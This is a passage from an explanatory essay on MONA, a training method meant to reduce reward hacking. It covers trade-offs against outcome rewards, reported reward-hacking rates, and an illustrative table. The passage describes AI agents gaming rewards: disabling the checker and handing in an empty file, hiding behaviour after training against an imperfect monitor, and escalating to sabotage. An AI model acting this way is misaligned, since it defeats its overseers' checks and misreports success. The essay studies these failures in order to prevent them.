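MONA agents should nearly always earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, because they don't try to maximise the total. Whether they are also less useful depends on how much of the lost reward came from cheating. In the test-writing task, the MONA agents were better programmers. In a task with a perfect reward, such as Go, lower reward would mean worse performance, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have made AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn.

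Filan thinks that example may be too pessimistic. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a strong player acting as judge might have approved it. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered look bad until a player has followed them for about ten moves, and these would be harder to learn from approval. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval from a good amateur-level program to see how far it could surpass its judge. Lindner expects it could get well beyond human level, since people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves.

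Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected that developers could detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. Training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to hide its behaviour, which makes the remaining failures harder to find.

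The problem now looks harder for developers to fix than that advice implies. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt. Telling the model not to reward hack reduced the rate only to 70%, and asking it to use only methods the designer intended raised it to 95%. The testers detected this hacking, so the figures don't show that monitoring has failed. They also don't show how much of the hacking MONA would prevent, since it would not prevent any single-step hacks.

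### Which mistakes are worse?

The finish-or-wait task shows how each kind of training can fail. The "outcome reward" column gives the plan with the highest return, and the ratings come from a judge that assumes the agent is honest:

| Situation | Best plan under the outcome reward | Choice under ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| The judge and the checker are both accurate | Finish | Finish |
| The judge rates waiting at 1.2 | Finish | Wait forever |
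| The agent can disable the checker | Disable it and hand in an empty file | Finish |

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the checker is hard to fool, and a judge's errors are the greater danger. In VeriGate's experiments, accuracy fell when step scores replaced the checker. Those scores included credit for later steps, so the comparison isn't a direct test of MONA, but it gives little reason to replace a good checker. The case for MONA is strongest when the agent can influence its own evaluation, when success is hard to define, or when a mistake could do serious harm before anyone notices.

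A developer will also soon notice that an agent that waits forever is useless, whereas an agent that has disabled the checker appears to be doing unusually well. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models that learn to exploit their rewards can go on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage. On tasks where such behaviour is possible, a useless agent may be preferable to one that exploits its reward.

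Some developers use outcomes to decide when step ratings count. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a reward model that can use tools to check long pieces of work. The model earns rewards for using its tools, but only if its final judgment is correct. When the researchers removed that condition, the model searched too much, and when they rewarded only the final judgment, it searched too little. The condition prevents the model from collecting step rewards for pointless searches, but it doesn't help if the model can fool the final check, because the model then earns the step rewards as well.

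Another option is to train the agent on approval alone and use outcomes only to test the judge. If the trained agent never finishes its tasks, the developer can look for the error in the judge's ratings, correct it and train again. This keeps the outcome reward out of each training run, but outcomes still influence the judge. A developer who tries many judges and keeps the one whose agents score highest on outcomes may end up with a judge that approves of disabling the checker.
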